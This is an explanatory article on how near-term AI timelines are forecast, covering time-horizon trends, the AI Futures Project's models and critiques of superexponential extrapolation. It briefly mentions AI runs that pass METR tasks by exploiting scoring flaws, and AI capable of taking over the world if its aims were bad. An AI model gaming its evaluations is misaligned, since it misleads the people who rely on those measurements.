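# Near-Term AI Timelines: How They Are Forecast, How They Have Fared, and Whether Physical Limits Should Lengthen Them

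## What is a near-term AI timeline, and what would make one overconfident?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone. The milestone may be narrow, such as software that can replace a company's programmers, or broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. A near-term timeline puts a substantial share of its probability on the next few years. People have published timelines for decades. In 1999, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. The typical forecast has moved much closer in recent years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users'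 forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Press reports of a timeline usually give one year, but a careful forecaster has a probability distribution, which assigns some chance to every possible date and some to "never". Much of the confusion about near-term forecasts starts when people reduce that distribution to a single number.

### Mode, median and mean

Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, for an unspecified milestone. It uses only seven dates to keep the arithmetic short, and each of the later dates represents the years around it.

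| Year of arrival | Probability | Chance it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2070 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 2030. The mean, the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is about 2036. The three differ because the distribution has a long right tail. A milestone can't arrive before tomorrow, but it can slip by decades. Moving the last 10% from 2070 to 2100 raises the mean to 2039 but doesn't change the mode or median. If "never" has any probability, the mean is not finite, which is one reason forecasters tend to quote medians.

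This forecaster gives the milestone only a 35% chance of arriving by the end of the most likely year.

The median of a skewed forecast also moves later as years pass without the milestone. Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass without it and the forecaster learns nothing else. Rescaling the remaining 65% of the probability to 100% moves the median from 2030 to 2035. So a median that keeps moving later is weak evidence of a mistake, although a forecaster who is always too early would show the same pattern.

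Real forecasts have this shape. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarising this as "four years" because nearly everybody will hear "between three and five".

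The same thing happened to *AI 2027*, the scenario that did most to associate that year with the subject. In a note added to it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later; a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland puts those medians between 2028 and 2035. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with newer medians and reported the difference as a delay. The real delay is the change in each forecaster's median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

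A detailed scenario is even less likely to be right than the year it predicts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. As he recalls, the odds that the AIs would end up with the specific goals in the scenario were 10% or 20%.

### The milestones

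"AGI" is too loosely defined to forecast precisely. In one survey of AI researchers, two wordings of roughly the same idea produced median forecasts 69 years apart. The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term in its modelling and instead forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones, which other forecasters now also use.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company, if forced to choose, would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition. An AI is an AC if it could replace every human coder on a present-day AI project, using 5% of the project's computing power, and the work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This is hard to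 check from outside. No test score shows that an AI has reached the milestone, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what length of coding task an AI would have to manage to qualify.

Besides coding, research involves choosing a direction, deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power and working out what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. In AI 2027's earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, a SAR had to do the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies, which the team took to mean 30 times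 the speed and 30 times the numbers. The later definition drops that requirement, so SAR forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 refer to different milestones.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the standard from AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test in the *AI Futures Model* is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were placed in today's world with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It only needs to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half the country's AI computing power. The test excludes jobs that aren't remote, such as plumbing and nursing.

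Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the definition to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Ord's looser version is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

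The order is partly a matter of definition (in the *AI Futures Model* a SAR must also be an AC) and partly a prediction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for instance, expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI because a company would use the SAR to build it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complains that people use "timelines" for the wait until different events, including the first physical impact and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

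### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasters often conflate. A capability first exists when some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products and workflows. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure.

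AC, SAR and TED-AI are all capability milestones. A TED-AI might exist for some time while most office workers keep their jobs, because the test is whether it *could* automate the work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

How long the gaps last is an open question. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues cite this case but warn against relying on it, because software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help with its own adoption. Ord, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), argues for a lag by comparing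 a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has enormous potential but no experience of running a law firm. Ord estimates that it would take six months to 20 years before such a system could do senior work, depending on the job. Two people who agree on when a capability will exist could therefore still disagree by nearly 20 years about when it will matter.

### Calibration and the Brier score

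A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

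Suppose two forecasters each answer ten questions like "Will AI do this by the end of next year?", and six of the ten things happen. Ann gave all ten a 90% chance. Her penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the six that happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the four that didn't. The penalties total 3.30, so her score, the average over ten questions, is 0.33. Ben gave all ten a 60% chance. His penalty is 0.16 for each of the six and 0.36 for each of the four, which totals 2.40 and gives him a score of 0.24.

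Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. So Ann, who leaned the right way on six questions out of ten, did worse than someone with no opinion. Ben is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better than that, because he could not tell which six events would happen. A third forecaster who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the other four would score 0.01. Good forecasting requires distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, as well as calibration.

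Scoring a timeline this way requires turning it into yes-or-no questions. The invented forecast above gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, that answer scores 0.01 and a sceptic's answer of 1% scores 0.0001. The difference is tiny, so non-arrival would be very weak evidence about which forecast was better. If the milestone does arrive by then, the 10% answer scores 0.81 and the sceptic's scores 0.98, which is worse.

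A deeper problem is that each milestone arrives at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. We can check forecasters on smaller questions, such as next year's test scores or revenues, and some do well. But applying that record to an unprecedented event requires a further assumption.

### Overconfidence and bias

A timeline is overconfident when it concentrates probability in a narrower range of dates than the forecaster's knowledge warrants. Over many such forecasts, the truth falls outside the 80% intervals much more than a fifth of the time. Short and long timelines can both be overconfident. If a milestone arrives in 2033, a forecaster whose 80% interval was 2027 to 2029 and one whose interval was 2045 to 2055 were both overconfident, the first too early and the second too late.

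Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, left very little room for delay when he wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" no later than 2030. The AI Futures Project may have erred in the other direction, by giving too little probability to fast progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues there used estimates by the evaluation group METR to calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by that month at under 4%. One surprise doesn't prove that the model was too narrow, since 4% events do happen and METR's estimates are rough. Still, a group with a reputation for forecasting early dates had underestimated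 the speed-up.

Bias, a separate fault, means that the distribution is centred in the wrong place. Over many forecasts, a biased forecaster's errors mostly lean one way, whereas a forecaster who is overconfident but unbiased misses on both sides. Forecasters can correct bias by shifting the distribution and overconfidence by widening it. We usually can't tell from a single missed date whether the cause was bias, overconfidence or bad luck.

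Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He keeps it wide because he thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range. That seems a sensible default, but a forecast this wide will score worse than a narrower one whenever the evidence supports the narrower one, and it is disputed whether the evidence now does.

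### The two claims to be tested

One claim is that current trends support dates within a few years. Provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, Lifland and colleagues now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance to TED-AI before 2028. The other claim is that physical and industrial limits should push such dates back, because chips, power stations, buildings, factories and robots all take time to make. Even the *AI Futures Model* allows that limits on chip production, energy and investment could bend the trend downwards. The two claims conflict only in part, because the argument from physical limits may hold for one target and fail for another. A shortage of chips or electricity would delay the capability itself, while slow factory-building would mostly delay the transformation. Physical limits may also change the shape of a forecast more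 than its centre. For example, a one-in-five chance that chip supply stalls makes late dates more likely but 2027 only a little less likely.

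## How do forecasters turn trends into a date?

Most near-term dates come from the same kind of calculation. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, estimates its current level, decides what level the milestone would require, and works out how long the quantity will take to reach that level. The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations in unusual detail, which makes them the easiest to follow. It made the first for AI 2027 and has revised the method several times since.

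### The AI 2027 scenario

Five people published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a less detailed scenario in 2021 in which he anticipated several later developments, including export controls on AI chips. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material as a readable story.

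The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its AI agents are unreliable in mid-2025, automate much of its coding in 2026 and take over its research during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so the dates in the story depend a good deal on judgement.

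Alongside the story, the team built a numerical model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone was more demanding than the later Automated Coder (AC). It required an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. The simpler version of the model extended a trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post in which the team replaced this method, gives the simpler version's results with every input set to its median. The superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if the trend was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last, and 20 months later, in September 2028, if it was exponential.

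### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend came from METR, whose researchers wanted to measure AI ability in human terms. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents seemed to fail more from trouble stringing many steps together than from a lack of knowledge. Tasks that take people longer usually have more steps, and human completion time predicted AI success well.

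METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. The tasks are self-contained, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

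An AI then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. What remains is a success rate for every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to these rates. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)ᵏ)

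Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a hypothetical AI has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and k equal to 1. On this curve, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 80% at a three-hour task, 50% at a 12-hour task and 20% at a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Forecasters tend to use the 80% horizon because an AI that fails half the time can't replace a human coder.

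The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so two hours on this scale is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than to two hours from somebody who knows the project.

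### The measured values

The table shows how far the horizon has risen. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
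| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of tasks that the best AIs couldn't do. Cotra, who works there, does not take the 12 hours literally. In March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate that fix and are probably a little high. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

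*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, replaces METR's old plot with one that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

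The doubling time depends on which tasks METR includes and which years it counts. Version 1.1 of METR's method, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. For models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. It fell because the revised tasks changed METR's estimates for models it had already measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

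Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the doubling time of METR's time horizons less than it affects the horizons themselves. METR's method treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that dropping these simplifications changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time. If METR did this, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the trend understates recent growth.

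### Extrapolating to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a required level is:

T = D × log₂(H\* / H₀)

D is the doubling time, H₀ is today's horizon and H\* is the horizon required. The logarithm counts the doublings.

Suppose the best AI in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of three hours, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow about 667-fold, which takes about 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, T is about 38 months and the milestone arrives in June 2029. If each takes 5.5 months, T is about 52 months and the milestone arrives in August 2030.

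Both doubling times come from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a median of 5.5 months until April 2026, when the project announced that Kokotajlo had cut his to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They cited METR's version 1.1 and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with some smaller changes, these revisions moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

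The reduction in the required horizon was a judgement, and such judgements can vary widely. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was unsure whether an AI would need a horizon of one month or 100 years.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months | 32 months |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months | 52 months |
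| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | 44 months | 60 months |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | 64 months | 88 months |

An error in today's horizon matters much less than an error in the doubling time, which changes the time allowed for every doubling in the forecast. If the three-hour figure were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date would move by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate.

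The November figures hardly change the date. If the 80% horizon is again a quarter of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week implies an 80% horizon of 10 hours. Reaching a work-year would then take 7.6 more doublings, or about 28 months at 3.6 months each, which gives a date in early 2029.

All of this assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AIs. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose at a nearly constant rate with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading AIs moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.7, so doubling times measured across it probably exaggerate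 the pace at longer horizons.

### What a superexponential curve changes

The AI Futures Project expects later doublings to be quicker for a theoretical reason. If AIs eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.2. The work-year horizon then arrives after about 25 months instead of 38, in May 2028. All the remaining doublings, however many there are, fit into the next 15 months. The required horizon therefore matters less, because the curve passes from one work-year to 100 and beyond in little more than a year.

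The effect was larger in the team's full model. With Kokotajlo's other December 2025 inputs unchanged, switching from a superexponential to an exponential curve delayed the predicted arrival of AC by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about 4 months, the exponential curve gave a date of 2030.

The data do not settle whether growth is exponential or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted its measurements up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). Growth since 2024 has been faster than before, which might be the start of an upward bend. Kokotajlo leaned against that reading in December 2025 because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones with no reason to grow faster than exponentially. AI companies had also just greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward,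 and could not keep scaling it up so quickly. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the 89 and 131 days that version 1.1 gave for different starting years, and shows no clear bend either way. There is a good argument that the curve must bend eventually, but forecasters can't tell from it whether the bend comes at a time horizon of one week or ten years.

### The AI Futures Model

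A simple extrapolation treats progress as a function of time alone. If companies start buying chips more slowly, or AIs start doing the research, the old doubling time no longer applies. In December 2025, the team released the AI Futures Model, which is meant to represent the causes of progress.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that trains with four times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute. The original version of the model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. The forecast date then depends on how fast effective compute grows.

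Training compute follows a projection that the team supplies. Software efficiency comes from research, which the model represents with two relationships:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)ᵝ

Throughput is the rate at which a company can run experiments. It depends on coding labour, from people and AIs, and on experimental compute, the computing power available for testing ideas. With better taste, researchers learn more from each experiment. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles too.

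These relationships form a loop. More efficient software produces more capable AIs, which write more of the code and later choose better experiments. That raises research effort, which makes the software more efficient again. The loop weakens if coding no longer limits the company's progress. Even when AIs can write any experiment in minutes, the company still has to wait for chips to run it, so further gains in coding add less and less.

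Once coding is fully automated, most of the remaining speed-up has to come from research taste, the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. The team estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other measures. Newer evidence is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste problems with checkable answers. METR's November tests included a more open-ended problem, in which AIs had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The second result seems more relevant to a Superhuman AI Researcher, because designing an evaluation is much closer to what a research leader does.

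The team also asks whether better taste could sustain the acceleration without further help from coding or chips. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the median case of December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. With Lifland's inputs, doublings sped up in 38% of simulations.

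With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the AI 2027 model had with its superexponential curve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research. The old model had assumed that if AIs doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast permanently. In the new one, the rate of improvement jumps and then gradually falls back as ideas get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AIs partway to the superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of a programming error. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounts for about another year, the need for compute to run experiments for about one more, and changes to other inputs for the remaining year. The pseudonymous blogger titotal had criticised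 the old model at length in 2025. Nearly all of the five-year shift came from changes in the team's modelling and assumptions rather than from new observations of AI.

### Uplift as an anchor

In August 2026 the team added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an AC needs. It did so because it is unclear which time horizon an AC needs, and because people who disagree about how superexponential the curve is get very different dates.

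The replacement that the team likes best is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at a leading company. With no useful AI the uplift is 1x, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. Lifland and colleagues present a simple version of the calculation with three inputs, which has the same form as the one for time horizons:

T = D × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that it would be 20x at AC, and that uplift minus one would double every 5 months. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

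Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a much earlier date. In April 2026 their estimates of uplift averaged 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Uplift minus one had therefore grown twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the latest survey followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. The team corrected for this by treating the model as if it had appeared when the trend would have produced it, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. To reach 20x, uplift minus one has to rise from 3 to 19, or about 2.7 doublings. That takes about nine months and gives a date of May 2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's medians.

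| Uplift today | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift at AC | Time needed | Date, from mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |

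The 1.2x in the last row is the top of a range, 1.04x to 1.2x, from a study of AI-assisted programmers that METR reported in February 2026. METR thought both figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Survey estimates tend to be too high, because people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as an earlier METR study found. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these sources and a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the speed-up of all AI research labour, not just coding, at 1.7x.

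Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff matters less for the doubling time, because a constant bias largely cancels out when comparing surveys. That is reasonable, but enthusiasm for a new model could easily make the bias grow. He settled on a doubling time of 5 months, longer than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

The team started from the full model's median requirement of 32x and lowered it to 20x, because the model leaves out the possibility that companies will use AIs to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Using 32x instead of 20x delays AC by less than four months, since the two figures are less than one doubling apart. With time horizons, the choice between one work-month and 100 work-years changed the date by more than three years. With uplift, the date also depends less on how superexponential the curve is. These are the team's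 main reasons for preferring uplift, and they are good ones.

The uplift method measures the present much less well than the time-horizon method does. METR publishes its task timings, its success rates and an interval for each horizon. Nobody has a comparable series for uplift inside the leading companies, and the available figures for current uplift range from 1.04x to 4x. Changing only the starting point from 1.2x to 4x brings AC forward by about 20 months. The uplift method's starting point is therefore less certain than its endpoint, though better data could fix that. The time-horizon method starts from a measurement, but forecasters have to guess its endpoint, and it is less clear that any data could remove the guesswork before an AC exists.

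The full model is more complicated because it represents coding as a range of tasks, some much harder to automate than others. Its date for AC depends on how the difficulty is spread and at what capability level the last tasks are automated. Forecasters work out both from today's uplift and its doubling time. Uplift grows roughly exponentially for some time, then faster as AC approaches.

### Revenue as an anchor

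The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. Forecasters treat sales as a rough measure of ability, on the assumption that customers pay more for AI that can do more. An earlier, cruder version projected the combined revenue of frontier AI companies forward until it matched most of the world economy. That revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year at the end of 2031.

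The August 2026 version relates revenue to AI capability instead of to time. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Relating revenue to capability lets the forecast account for changes in the pace of progress, such as if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. The team then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reached AC.

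Revenue is the best measured of the three quantities but the least direct indicator of AI progress. A company can increase it without improving its AI, by moving chips from research to serving customers or by raising its margins. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the team expected a slowdown and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold growth, a further tenfold rise takes 17 months instead of 12.

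### From the model to a published forecast

The model runs thousands of simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of results gives a probability distribution. Each forecaster supplies their own inputs and decides how much weight to give each anchor. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident.

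It is a weak reason, because one person chose the inputs for all three, and the anchors share the same projections of computing power and the same account of how research works. An error in either would move all the dates together. The team says it tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's output before setting the uplift inputs.

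The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. Kokotajlo stayed close to it, narrowing the distribution slightly and moving it one month earlier to reflect how closely events had followed AI 2027. Lifland moved AC later, as in December, mainly because the model may have limitations that nobody has noticed and because AI companies may run short of useful training data. Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Their published distributions for AC in August 2026 were:

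| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and much of their evidence, but their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates differ by 40 years. They agree much more about the earliest plausible dates than about the latest ones. Their forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The team's earlier forecasts were unclear about this assumption, though some members were already making it. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may deliberately slow development would expect later dates than all of these, including those in the November 2026 update, which moved the forecasts earlier again.

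## Do those calculations stand up to criticism?

Critics question whether the AI Futures Project had good grounds for projecting that METR's trend would curve upwards, and whether success on METR's tasks is good evidence of how well an AI would do the work required inside a real company.

### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a review of the AI 2027 timelines model that covered both its text and its code. The main target was the superexponential curve, to which the model's two main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, had each given a probability of 40–45%. The curve started in 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10% less time than the one before.

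Added together, these doublings take a finite time, even though there are infinitely many of them:

S = 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same list without its first term, so S − 0.9S = 4.5 and S = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the start. In general, if the first doubling takes D months and each later doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before, the total time approaches D / a months. Neither today's horizon nor the required horizon appears in that formula, so they have little influence on the date.

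The table shows this for the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, which were 1.5 work-months for Jurkovic and 10 work-years for Lifland. It leaves out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
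| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user put a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the team's simulation. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can't do anything, so the measured starting point clearly did not produce the early dates.

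A formula that breaks down in 2029 may still be a good approximation until 2027, and titotal allowed for that defence. But the defence requires a reason to choose this particular curve, and the team's reasons were weak. One was that companies had started releasing models sooner after finishing them, but this counts against the curve, because it means progress was slower than the release dates suggest. If two models come out 24 months apart, and the company finished the older one seven months before release and the newer one a month before, it finished them 30 months apart.

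The team also guessed that moving from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as moving from one-hour to one-week tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. That may be true of people, but titotal doubted it for AIs, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

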